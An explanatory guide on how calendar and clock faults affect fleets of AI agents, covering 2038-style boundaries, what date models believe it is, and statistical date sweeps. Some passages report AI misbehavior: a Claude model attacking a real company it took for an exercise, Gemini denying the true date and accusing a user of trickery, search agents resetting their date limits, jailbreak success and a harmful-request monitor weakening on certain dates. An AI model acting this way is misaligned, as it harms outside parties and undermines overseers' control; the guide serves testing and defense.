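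A model can follow its instructions correctly and still do damage because of a date fault. Suppose an insurer's AI agents are instructed to delete warranties that have ended. An old database field stores the end date as 32-bit Unix time without checking the range. A warranty that runs until January 2040 is past the format's January 2038 limit, so the database returns a date in 1903. The agents then delete this valid warranty and every other one that ends after the limit.

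### How to test the clocks

GAO's guide told agencies to start with an inventory. For each component, an engineer should record how it stores dates and where it gets the time, along with any pivot year, firmware reference date or certificate end date. If a supplier won't release its code, the engineer has to ask for this information and test the product from the outside. The tests can then go in this order:

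1. **Isolate a copy.** Microsoft's *Windows Operating System Interactions with BIOS and Real Time Clock* told Y2K testers to disconnect the machine from the network and switch off time synchronization before changing the date. The Epochalypse Project warns that careless time testing can cause real disruption. An agent also needs fake tools and test accounts, or it may email real customers about subscriptions that expired in 2038.
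2. **Run through the boundary.** Set the clock a few minutes before the date, give the agent an ordinary job and let the time pass while it works. Check the date in the prompt, the job's result, the next scheduled jobs and the order of the logs.
3. **Cross it while switched off.** Route Fifty (1999) told a reader that some older PCs moved to the new century correctly when they were on but not when they were off. Shut the machine down before the boundary and start it afterwards. Do the same with a sleeping session.
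4. **Go back.** GAO asked for both forward and backward time testing. Return the clock to today and look for anything left over from the false future, such as a note that stays at the top of the agent's memory because its date is 2038.
5. **Test recovery.** Restore a backup from before the boundary, replace an expired certificate and confirm that staff can do the most important work without the agents. Record how long each takes.

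The table gives the dates to try. In each case the tester should include the moments just before and just after.

| Boundary | Date | Likely sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Leap day | 29 February 2028 | An error, or a date that doesn't exist |
| Last day of a leap year | 31 December 2028 | An error on day 366 |
| NTP | 7 February 2036 | A date in 1900 |
| Signed 32-bit Unix time | 19 January 2038 | 13 December 1901 |
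| 10-bit GPS week | 20 November 2038 | A jump back to April 2019 |
| GPS firmware reference | 1,024 weeks after the reference date | A jump back to that date |
| Two-digit pivot | First year outside the window | A date 100 years too early |
| Certificate | Its own end date | Refused connections |

The tester should also leave the clock at today's date and enter dates from beyond each boundary, because programs that work with future dates fail first. CFO's *Testing the Code* describes a Y2K tool, priced at $10,000 to $30,000, that made an old program treat any chosen date as the current one. Free software can now do this for many programs. Such software is convenient for a first check, but it may change the date for only one program, so the operating system and hardware clock still need their own test.

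GAO expected testing to take more than half of the resources for Y2K work. It also estimated that formal testing finds only 80 to 90% of software errors and that the rest appear when the software is in use. So even after a clean test, people who can repair the system should be on duty when a known date arrives.

### How much the work is worth

People disagree about whether repairs prevented a disaster in 2000 or experts exaggerated the danger. That disagreement matters to anyone deciding how much to spend preparing for 2038.

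The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on Y2K. Organizations reported hundreds of failures in the first weeks of 2000. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies charged customers twice and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage, but none of the failures caused serious disruption. The Senate committee judged that the spending had been necessary. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) found that most failures were minor and that organizations had dealt with almost all of them by correcting systems or using backup plans. Both bodies had urged people to do this work for years, so they were not neutral judges of it.

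The committee's own report contains some of the best evidence that the problem was exaggerated. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3% of embedded chips, the small computers inside machines, to fail. After testing in the last months of 1999, the forecast fell to 0.001%. Countries that had started late also had fewer problems than the committee expected. The committee suggested that these countries had learned from those that started early and had done more in the last two months than outsiders realized. Many countries and organizations had just set their clocks back, which postponed the permanent repair.

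The number of failures is uncertain too. Companies had no reason to publicize their mistakes, and 32 countries officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had found many there.

Two-digit years did break software, and programmers could see this by moving a clock forward. But forecasts of chip failures were far too high until people tested the chips. The GPS rollover of 2019 allows a small comparison between updated and outdated equipment, because it reached both on the same night. Most receivers kept working, while New York's network took 11 days to recover fully because it lacked a firmware update. This is good evidence for making repairs, but it doesn't show whether $100 billion was the right amount to spend on Y2K.

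The committee did not expect widespread trouble in 2038, partly because Y2K had made people more aware of such dates. Umbelino says 2038 has "catastrophic potential" and points out that the internet has grown from about 50 million connected systems in 1999 to more than 30 billion, which the committee could hardly have foreseen. But the number of devices predicts harm poorly, as the forecasts for embedded chips showed.

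An operator can protect its own fleet without settling this argument. Moving the clock on one isolated copy takes little effort, and any arithmetic faults this reveals will also be in the other copies if they have the same software and settings.

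## Find out what date the model believes it is

An agent can have today's date at the top of its prompt and still search the web for last year's tax rates, or treat a file saved this morning as a mistake because its date seems to be in the future. After checking the software that supplies the date, a tester therefore has to check what the model does with it. Here, the date the model "believes" it is means the date that best fits its answers and actions, although the two may fit different dates.

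### Where a model's "now" comes from

Pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. The collection ends at the knowledge cutoff, but the model may behave as though the present were earlier. People keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the collection has relatively little text about the months just before the cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) counted phrases such as "In 2008" in the pre-training data of OLMo 2, a family of open models. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first part of the data and 2010 in the second, although the data ran to 2023.

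They also asked two OLMo 2 models about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics. After pre-training alone, the models gave the answer that was correct as of their cutoff 4% of the time and an older answer 81% of the time. A model can also place part of its training period in the future. In September 2025, Willison posted that Google's image model Nano Banana had described December 2024 as being in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025.

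Later training teaches the model which year to state when asked. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example requests paired with good answers, and it picks up the years that appear in those examples.

The prompt may then supply a different date. An open model comes with a chat template, code that arranges the messages into the text the model reads, and many templates add the date automatically. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) examined the templates of six models in *The Date You Didn't Set*. Five read the computer's clock. The template for Meta's Llama 3.1 writes 26 July 2024 unless the operator's software passes it another date. A company that overlooked this when starting a thousand copies in December 2026 would give them all a date more than two years old.

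Llama 3.2's template gets the current date from the system clock, but it falls back to the same July date if the operator runs it with an old version of a common software library. Zahran and colleagues found the July date in logs of a 27 September 2024 run on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models.

The supplier can also affect what date a model gives. The template for Qwen3, a model from Alibaba, contains no date. But *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, and the model gave the current date with an empty system prompt and no tools. If an operator splits a fleet between two suppliers, copies with identical weights could have different dates.

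### The year a model states and the year its grammar implies

Van Adrichem and colleagues compared two ways to find out what year a model believes it is. In one, they asked the model using ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the answers.

The other uses verb tense. Give a model the words "In 1960 there" and it will probably continue with "was", which implies that 1960 is in the past. Give it "In 2040 there" and "will" becomes more likely. The researchers did this for a long run of years. For each one they added up the probabilities of "was" and "were" and compared the total with that for "is", "are" and "will". The implied year is the first one in which the present and future forms win. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

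| Words given to the model | "was" or "were" | "is", "are" or "will" |
|---|---|---|
| In 2022 there | 80% | 14% |
| In 2023 there | 58% | 35% |
| In 2024 there | 39% | 54% |
| In 2025 there | 22% | 71% |

This model's implied year is 2024, whatever it answers when someone asks.

The researchers ran the tense test on 13 base models, which have had only pre-training. The implied year differed from the cutoff year by an average of 0.85 years. It matched exactly for four models, was one or two years early for eight, and was one year late for one. An older method, which looks for the month whose documents a model predicts most easily, was off by an average of 2.71 years on the same models.

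Asking base models for the date directly hardly worked. The smaller OLMo 2 model, which has about one billion weights, gave years that averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered 2023 every time.

To find out why, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with altered examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still answered consistently, but with 2021. When they added 200 to the years in the examples, it answered 2223. Training the model to follow instructions had made its answers consistent, and the years in the examples largely determined which year it gave.

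### Stating the year changes one and mostly leaves the other

Most operators deal with an out-of-date model by writing the date in the prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with the line "The current year is", followed by each year from 1900 to 2250. They used a version of the small OLMo 2 model that they had fine-tuned with such a line in its system prompt. The model's direct answer matched the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but the year inferred from its use of tense matched in 1.7%.

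The second figure understates how often stating the year works for an ordinary operator. Six of the 351 years matched, and all six must fall between 2019 and 2030 because the implied year never left that range. Stating the year therefore worked for half of the 12 years near the model's cutoff and for none of the other 339. A company whose model is three years out of date would be stating a year near the cutoff, but a success rate of one in two is still poor.

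Larger models did not reliably do better. The researchers gave the same test to nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families, including these four:

| Model and number of weights | Direct answer matched | Tense-based year matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 100% | 53.3% |

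Retraining didn't solve the problem either. Fine-tuning on shifted years easily changed the direct answer but moved the implied year only to targets fairly close to the cutoff. Editing the weights that link years to tenses brought the implied year within six years of the target in all eight trials, but the direct answer stayed at 2022 or 2023.

The internal activity of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model suggests a reason. The researchers found that a small part of this activity, at the last token of the year, controlled the tense. When they replaced it with the activity from another year, the tense changed to match. They found no comparable mechanism shared by all the direct questions. The model's choice of tense and its answers to direct questions therefore seem to depend on different mechanisms, so fixing one may not fix the other.

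None of the models in these experiments was a leading commercial system, and the retraining and editing used only the one-billion-parameter model. The study also did not test agents on tasks, and a model that continues "In 2025 there" with "will" might still book a flight for the right day. An early implied year is a good reason to check for date errors, but operators can't use it to predict how many there will be.

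### Having the time and not using it

Agents also need to notice how much time has passed. If a customer asks for a share price at noon and again at three, the agent should look it up again, but it shouldn't repeat the lookup if the customer asks twice for the radius of the Earth.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests this with TicToc, a set of 1,864 conversations in 76 settings. Some settings change within seconds, like a stock market, and some hardly ever change, like an archive. In each conversation, the agent has already looked something up, and the user then asks a question that depends on it. Each conversation has three versions, with a short, medium or long wait before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent in each version should use its tool again or answer from what it had. Of the 5,592 resulting cases,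 the researchers kept the 3,016 where people's preference was clear.

A model's score is the average of two percentages: how often it used the tool when people wanted it to, and how often it held back when they didn't. A model that always uses the tool gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, which averages to 50%, the same as guessing.

Without timestamps, the models had no way to know how long the wait had been, and the best of 18 scored just over 55%. But even when every message carried a timestamp, none scored above 65%. Most models simply used their tools more often, including when people thought it unnecessary. They also used tools more in longer conversations, which suggests they treated the number of messages as a rough measure of time.

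Some of the Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before they answer. Fewer than 4% of those texts contained a timestamp, even though the models had been given this information.

Reminding the models to be aware of the time elapsed had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, but did little for most others. Further training on the human judgments greatly improved every model Cheng and colleagues tried it on, all of which had eight billion weights or fewer. The 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. An operator can check by running a few such conversations with its own tools.

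### Models that reject the true date

Sometimes a model is given the correct date and rejects it. In the Google forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user told the model that it was 3 April 2025. The model replied that it was 3 April 2024 according to its "internal system clock", though it has no such clock. Its written reasoning rated a typo by the user as the most likely explanation, and its reply suggested that the clock was wrong on the computer that ran the user's script.

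Another person in the thread described trying to fix a fault in a company's login system while the model kept responding that a wrong date on the machine was the cause. The user lost time looking for a date problem that didn't exist. An agent with administrator rights might have changed the clock to the wrong date, which would have caused real login and certificate failures.

The next version, Gemini 3, had the same trouble. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day before its release in November 2025, it refused to accept that the year was 2025 and accused him of trickery. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's pre-training data stopped in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. Once it could look things up, it accepted the date and apologized.

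Search results don't always convince a model of the current date. A user of Gemini 3 Pro described its reasoning in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* in February 2026. The model treated real news stories from its own searches as satire, fiction or part of a test. In one case it took the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so someone who read only those would have missed the problem.

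Such reasoning could matter a good deal in an agent that can act. One of the Claude models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents attacked a real company because it assumed the company was part of an exercise. A model that takes today's date as a sign of a simulation could be more likely to make that mistake. It might instead behave better because it suspects a test, as some readers of the Gemini post joked. Nobody has measured which effect is more common when the date causes the suspicion.

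Models can deny events as well as dates. A few hours after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, journalists at WIRED asked several chatbots why it had happened. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen", according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. WIRED blamed the knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for that version. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* argues that the cutoff can't be the whole explanation, because the answers that Columbia's Tow Center collected were not consistently out of date. Whether a chatbot runs a search in a given conversation, and whether it relies on the results, must matter too.

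Training out all doubt about dates would be a mistake, because a faulty clock can set a computer's date to 1901, and an operator would want an agent to object. When Zahran and colleagues put 1 July 1963 into the prompt of a small Llama model, it wrote in one answer that this was before the birth of the computer. Computers already existed in 1963, but the model was right to doubt the date. A model should accept a true date it didn't expect and question one that can't be right. To tell these apart, it usually needs a second source, such as a time server or a search result.

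### Every copy falls behind together

If a model's data stops at the end of 2024 and the developer tests it in June 2025, the gap between the data and the current date is six months. An operator who still runs the same weights in December 2026 has a gap of almost two years, and nobody tested the model in that condition. The gap grows equally for every copy until the operator moves to a newer model.

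The gap between the real date and the date the model believes it is grows slowly, and it makes a thousand agents fail at once only when the correct action changes on a particular day. If a sales tax changes on 1 January 2027, every copy that relies on its memory of the old rate will start charging the wrong rate that morning.

The date line in the prompt can also hide the flaw until someone removes that line. Suppose the online shop with 10,000 customer-service agents accepts returns for 30 days. An engineer tidies the prompt and leaves out the date, and the provider doesn't add one. In the next conversation, each copy has only its training to go on, so an order from last week appears to come from the future. Some copies may ask the customer to check the receipt, and others may refuse the refund. A second copy that reviews refusals would have the same wrong year.

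A long interruption could have a similar effect on agents that don't notice how much time has passed, which is the weakness TicToc measures. If the provider has a six-hour outage, thousands of conversations resume at about the same time, each with stock levels and delivery times from before the outage. These agents will promise customers goods that have since sold out.

### How to measure the two dates

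A tester can do the following in an afternoon with one isolated copy:

1. Take the text saved for the inventory of inputs, check that it includes whatever the template writes, and prepare a second version with every date removed. If the provider adds a date that nobody can switch off, write that down, because the second version will then measure the provider's date as well as the model's training.
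2. Turn off web search and clock tools. Ask for the current year in ten different wordings, each in a new conversation. Record the most common answer, how many answers differ from it and how many times the model declines to say. This gives the stated year.
3. Run the tense test for each year from five years before the cutoff to five years after the real date. Some providers report the probability of each possible next word. With the others, ask the model to continue each phrase 50 times and count the tenses. Counting is cruder, and a chat model may need an instruction to continue the sentence without comment.
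4. Turn the usual tools back on and give the agent a few small jobs in which the year matters. Ask it to find the latest income tax rates and note the year it types into the search. Show it a healthy server's log with today's date and ask whether anything is wrong. Read the reasoning, if the provider shows it, for words such as "hypothetical", "simulated" or "future date".
5. Put timestamps in a conversation and ask for a stock level, then ask again after two minutes and, in a separate run, after two days. The agent should make a new check after two days.
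6. Repeat all of this with the second version of the prompt, and again whenever the model, template, software library or supplier changes.

Stated year minus implied year gives the disagreement. The tester should also compare each of them with the real year, as in this invented result from December 2026:

| Measurement | With the date in the prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated year | 2026 | 2024 |
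| Tense-based year | 2024 | 2024 |
| Disagreement | 2 years | None |
| Year in the tax search | 2025 | 2024 |

With the date in its prompt, this model gave the correct year when asked but searched for the wrong year's tax rates, so a tester who only asked what year it was would have passed it. Without the date, the year it stated and the year it searched for were both wrong by the same two years, so there was no disagreement between them. A disagreement of zero is therefore a good sign only if the stated year is also correct.

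The search result should carry more weight than the tense result because it is an error in the agent's work. Ordinary code can prevent many such errors. The shop's software can calculate whether an order is less than 30 days old and give the agent the answer, and it can add the year to a search before sending it, so the model has fewer chances to use its own idea of the date. The tester still has to check whether a different date changes the decisions left to the model, which can happen even in tasks that have nothing to do with time.

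## Test whether behavior changes with the date

A date sweep repeats the same tasks while changing only the date the tester gives the model. If an agent handles refunds correctly up to 31 December but starts refusing them on 1 January, a sweep run months earlier can find the fault before it reaches customers.

Almost any small change to a prompt changes some of a model's answers, so a tester has to know how much variation is normal before attributing a difference to a particular date.

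### What an ordinary change of date does

Zahran and colleagues tested six open models on general knowledge, math, coding and following instructions, using questions that didn't depend on the date. They turned off the randomness in the models' answers, so a second run with the same date produced identical text. In the median test, switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 changed the result on 6.6% of questions, from right to wrong or the reverse. The score moved by only 2.3 points because most of the gains and losses cancelled out. Moving the date by one day changed 4.3% of the results, about as many as changing how many requests the computer processed together.

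Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine models on every date in 2024. The gap between a model's best and worst date averaged 2.5 points on multiple-choice questions and 7.75 points on math problems, and the largest was 14.4 points. Even a little random noise on each date would put the best and worst of 366 results far apart. No date was bad for models in general. On a typical date, two models were both above or both below their own yearly averages 51% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Rewording the system prompt changed one model's score as much as changing the date did.

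For a fleet of agents, the danger depends on how similar their jobs are. If a thousand agents do a thousand different jobs, a new date might change the results of 66 of them, roughly half for the better, and nobody would notice. But if all thousand run the same refund check on nearly identical orders, and that check is sensitive to the date, most of them could change their answer on the same night.

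Answers tend to change with the date when the model gives them a low probability. Llama 3.1 8B gave an average probability of 84% to the answers that stayed the same all year and 42% to those that changed. A sweep of dates should therefore start with decisions that many copies make and for which the model gives the leading options similar probabilities.

### How to run a date sweep

1. Choose jobs that the fleet really does, including some in which the agent could do damage, and connect it to fake tools. Keep the model version, instructions and settings the same throughout. Save the complete prompt from every run, because none of the 11 testing programs that Zahran and colleagues examined fixes the date by default.
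2. Move every date by the same number of days. This includes dates in the prompt, the customer's messages, the database, the tools' replies and the answer key.
3. Include today's date, several ordinary dates and the boundaries at which the surrounding software may fail, such as a leap day or the end of a year. Add 1 January 1970, which a broken clock may supply. Write each date in the format that the live product uses.
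4. Run one ordinary date twice, as if it were two different dates. The difference between the two sets of results shows how much variation to expect when nothing has changed.
5. Repeat each task several times on each date, with the same randomness setting as in the live product. Mix the dates together instead of finishing one before starting the next, so that an outage or an unannounced update doesn't affect only one of them.
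6. Record harmful actions separately from success.

The second step causes the most trouble. Suppose a test on Saturday, 5 December 2026, concerns an order from 20 November. To move the test to leap day, 29 February 2028, the tester adds 451 days to both dates, so the order now comes from 14 February and is still 15 days old. But 29 February 2028 is a Tuesday. If the shop is closed at weekends, the change of weekday may also change the right answer. The tester can check for this by also running the task on 22 February 2028, the Tuesday before. A fault that appears on the 29th but not on the 22nd is much more likely to come from the leap day.

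Mistakes in the data can look like mistakes by the agent. τ-bench is a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks. Of its 50 original airline tasks, 24 have known faults, according to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page on them. Some have wrong answer keys, and some refer to past dates that make the requested action impossible, according to HAL's page for the 26 tasks it kept. An agent that correctly refuses to change a flight that has already left would fail such a task.

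The date format matters too. In *Profanity Patterns*, Schultz (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to type a swear word eight times, and the model sometimes refused. The pattern of refusals over the year changed when he wrote the date in words instead of numbers. A sweep of dates in a different format from the one the product uses may therefore miss a fault that customers will encounter.

No practical set of tests can show that every date is safe. In another of Schultz's tests, GPT-3.5 played a salesman who had to reply with only a discount. When the prompt gave the date as 28 May 2024, the model produced gibberish full of the word "may". Zahran and colleagues used a search program to look for harmful dates in any year. They found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.5 points lower on general knowledge when the date was 17 January 3846, mostly because it refused to answer. Its score did not drop when the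 date was 14 July of the same year. Operators don't need to prepare for 3846, but the result shows that testing only one day in each year could miss a fault like this.

### The airline test

A sweep of tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, appeared to show a large effect of the date. It ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50 airline tasks, five times each, on 15 dates. The agent passed all five trials on 34% of the tasks when given dates in 2024 and on 56% when given dates in 2029.

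Requiring an agent to pass five times out of five makes small changes in reliability look large. An agent that passes a task 80% of the time will pass it five times in a row only 33% of the time. If its pass rate rises to 90%, it will pass five in a row 59% of the time. A modest improvement in each trial could therefore account for most of the jump.

The jump might also be chance. The smallest p-value among the comparisons between dates was 0.007, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur 0.7% of the time if the date had no effect. Researchers often treat p-values below 0.05 as significant, but this test compared 14 dates with a fifteenth. If the comparisons were independent and the date had no effect, at least one p-value of 0.007 or lower would turn up about 9% of the time. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which lowers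 the threshold to about 0.0036, so the airline result is not significant after correction.

Even 0.007 may be too favorable, because five trials of the same task are not independent. If a task has a wrong answer key, the agent may fail all five. Some of the shifted data also contained errors, so the tasks may not have been the same on every date.

The agent passed all five trials on 17 tasks with the 2024 dates and on 28 with the 2029 dates. The results for each task would help show whether this difference is due to chance. If 11 tasks improved and none got worse, chance would produce such a one-sided result about one time in a thousand. If 15 improved and 4 got worse, the totals would be the same, but chance would produce a split that uneven about one time in fifty. If these two dates were chosen because their results were far apart, the analysis would also have to allow for the 105 possible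 pairs among 15 dates.

The airline test is a good reason to run a larger one, but it does not show that the date changed the agent's performance. The apparent change was also an improvement, and a pass rate does not measure whether the failures did any damage.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose an agent passes 64% of its trials, and the tester wants to detect a change of 5 points. The usual aim is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size if it exists. For two dates and the ordinary 0.05 limit, the number of trials needed on each date is roughly:

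n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

In this formula, p is the pass rate and d is the change. The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p = 0.64 and d = 0.05, n is about 1,450. The airline test had 250 trials on each date, enough to detect a change of about 12 percentage points if the trials were independent.

Comparing more dates takes more trials. With the Bonferroni limit for 14 comparisons, the tester needs about 2,600 trials on each date, or 39,000 for all 15. Working in two stages takes fewer trials. The tester first runs a small sweep to find the most suspicious date, then runs a new test comparing only that date with an ordinary one. The second test makes a single comparison, so it needs about 2,900 trials across the two dates, fewer than the 3,750 in the airline test. It must use new runs because the tester chose the date based on the old ones.

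These figures assume that every trial is independent, which can be far from true. Miller (2024) gives an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, and accounting for this tripled the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the score.

Miller recommends comparing results question by question when two models take the same test, and the same method works for two dates. For each task, the tester subtracts the pass rate on one date from the pass rate on the other. The average difference is the estimated effect, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. With invented numbers, 50 tasks might have an average difference of 4 points and a standard deviation of 20. The standard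 error is then 20 ÷ √50, or 2.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.5 to 9.5, so the date might have made the agent slightly worse or much better.

This calculation treats each task as one piece of evidence, however many times the tester repeats it. It also removes much of the noise caused by differences in task difficulty, so it often needs fewer trials than the formula above. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for these comparisons.

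Miller also warns against turning down a model's randomness to get steadier results, because this changes the behavior the tester wants to measure. Zahran and colleagues removed randomness in their experiments, which was sensible for isolating the effect of the date. But an operator who wants to know what customers will experience should leave the setting unchanged.

### Did GPT-4 write less in winter?

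The best-known claim that the date affects a model's behavior comes from December 2023, when users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and called the behavior unintentional. Some users suggested that the model had learned from human writing that people do less work in December. If so, every copy that had been given the date would have started doing less work at the same time.

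The developer Rob Lynch tested this idea on GPT-4 Turbo. He gave the model the same coding task with a system prompt that set the month as May or December, and collected 477 answers for each month. The answers averaged 4,298 characters in May and 4,086 in December, a drop of about 5%. The difference had a p-value below 0.00000023.

Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that the lengths did not follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that Lynch's test assumes. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, he ran a more suitable test and found no significant difference. That result counts against the claim, but the objection about normality is weaker than it sounds, because with 477 answers in each group, the averages will usually be close to normally distributed even if the individual lengths are not.

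A more basic problem is that Lynch compared two months on one task, so even a real difference might have had nothing to do with winter. Replacing "May" with "December" in a system prompt can change the output just because the words are different. To test for a winter slowdown, he would have needed all twelve months and a variety of tasks. He also measured length, but a shorter program may work just as well.

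Later sweeps make a general winter effect unlikely. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no trend over the year common to the nine models they tested. Individual models can still be sensitive to the month. Zahran and colleagues report that January dates changed the output of Llama 3.2 3B five times as much as a typical date did, while the year mattered more for Mistral and gpt-oss. An operator should therefore test its own model across the year and not assume that December matters most.

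In Schultz's swearing test, the share of requests that GPT-3.5 obeyed ranged from about 30% to 90% across seven consecutive dates. With 100 requests per date and a true rate of 50%, chance alone would usually produce results between about 40% and 60%, so the date text clearly mattered. Schultz then ran the test for every day of three years and saw monthly waves in the results, but these are doubtful because he plotted 15-day averages, and averaging neighboring days can produce smooth waves from random noise.

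### When a date brings in outside knowledge

A date can also change an answer by indicating which period a task belongs to. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) examines this in economic forecasting. Economists often test a model by asking it to "forecast" a past year and telling it to ignore everything it knows about later events. The paper tests whether models follow that instruction.

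They gave three open models the US interest rate, inflation and economic growth for a real date, such as 15 May 2005, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. Then they gave the same figures with the date changed to 15 February 2030. In the first test, the prompt banned any knowledge from later than three years before the real date. A model that followed this instruction should have made much the same forecasts for both dates, because the figures and permitted knowledge were the same.

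The researchers did this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each real date and 100 for its fake counterpart. They compared the full distribution of forecasts as well as the average. All three models failed the test on all three economic measures, and the result remained clearly significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 80 dates. The models also failed a second test, in which the prompt allowed knowledge up to the real date.

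The gaps were especially large around the financial crisis and the pandemic. Every model forecast lower interest rates, inflation and growth when the figures were dated November 2008 than when the same figures were dated 2030. The models' explanations usually treated the 2008 figures as the start of a recession. Some explanations mentioned events from the banned period, but others seemed to rely only on the permitted figures. A tester who read one of those without running the 2030 version would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

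Such a difference could also come from sensitivity to the date itself. To check, the researchers compared forecasts for different future dates up to 2035, which the models could know nothing about, and these usually differed much less. One model's growth forecasts did vary with the season, so the researchers repeated its test with a 2030 date in the same month as the real date and still found large differences.

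In a sweep that includes past dates, an agent that becomes more cautious about loans when the date is November 2008 may be reacting to what it learned about the financial crisis, which is a different problem from a calendar fault. The airline test has a similar weakness, because it compares 2024, before Claude Sonnet 4.5's release, with 2029, well after it. To separate the two effects, a tester can compare several dates that all fall after the model's release. Changing the date in the prompt may also leave some of the model's assumptions about the current date unchanged, since van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year a model states can differ from the year its verb tenses imply.

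Search tools can also bring in outside knowledge. In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) built agents that filled in missing words in summaries of scientific papers. The agents could search Google, but only for pages from before a chosen date. The researchers scored how close each completed summary was to the original in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match.

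GPT-3.5, the weakest model, depended most on the search date. When half the words in papers from 2015 were missing, its scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.78 across three search date limits, while GPT-4o's stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. When the search found nothing useful, an agent could draw on the model's training data instead. One agent, working on the discovery of the Denisovans, an extinct group of humans, reasoned that the work was not yet known at the search date and completed the text from that data.

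The agents also tended to reset the date limit, so the researchers had to add an instruction forbidding it. In a date sweep, an agent that did this could read today's pages while its prompt gives the year as 2029. The limit should therefore be set in the search software, where the agent can't change it, and the tester should record the date used in every search.

### Count harmful actions separately

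A pass rate treats every failure alike. An agent that asks an unnecessary question fails, and so does one that cancels the wrong customer's flight. In this invented example, a tester runs the same jobs 1,000 times on each of two dates:

| Result | Ordinary date | Suspicious date |
|---|---|---|
| Did the job correctly | 640 | 690 |
| Failed without doing harm | 340 | 270 |
| Took a harmful action | 20 | 40 |

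The pass rate rose by 5 points on the suspicious date, but the number of harmful actions doubled. A tester who looked only at the pass rate would think the agent did better on that date. Before the sweep, the tester should decide which actions count as harmful, such as deleting a record, sending money without approval or turning off a log. The fake tools should record these actions, because the agent's final message may leave them out.

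Princeton HAL scores safety separately from accuracy on its 26 airline tasks. One agent completed 59.2% of the tasks and had a safety score of 0.95, while another completed 73.8% and scored 0.93. The difference in safety is small, but it shows that an agent with a higher pass rate isn't always safer.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) offers a method for measuring harmful tendencies in models changed by further training. The method would also suit a date sweep. It first compares a model with itself to measure the noise, then checks that the test can detect a harmful change of known size. In a sweep, the tester could alter a copy of the model so that it skips a required confirmation in one job out of twenty on a chosen date. If the sweep doesn't detect this change, it is too small to find a real fault of that size.

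In Kaplan's first trial, the overall score across seven kinds of behavior did not change, although two of them, seeking extra resources and accepting human control, shifted clearly. Averaging many kinds of harm into one number can hide changes in individual kinds.

Kaplan also found that a model's reasoning can hide a change in its behavior. After training on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful, Qwen3.5-9B still answered like a model trained only on good advice when it reasoned first. With reasoning turned off, its behavior got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. Operators often turn reasoning down to save money, so a tester should run the sweep with every reasoning setting the fleet uses.

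There is little direct evidence that ordinary dates make models more dangerous. Zahran and colleagues collected 786 jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, that had all worked on Llama 3.2 3B with one date. On eight other dates from 2024 to 2026, between 68% and 85% still worked. Because the researchers had chosen only prompts that worked on the first date, changing the date could only lower the success rate, so the drop doesn't show that the first date was unusually dangerous. They did not test whether prompts that had failed would start to work. When they used harmless questions that sounded dangerous, no date in those years significantly changed how often any model refused.

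The most worrying result concerned a monitor, a program that checked the model's internal activity for signs of harmful requests. On the date used to set it up, it missed 2.4% of harmful requests. On dates in mid-December 2024 and in mid-January, it missed between 3.7% and 4.4%, although it still caught the jailbreaks in the test. If an operator uses one monitor for a whole fleet, a change of date could weaken it for every copy at once, even if the agents behave as before. The sweep should therefore include the monitors.

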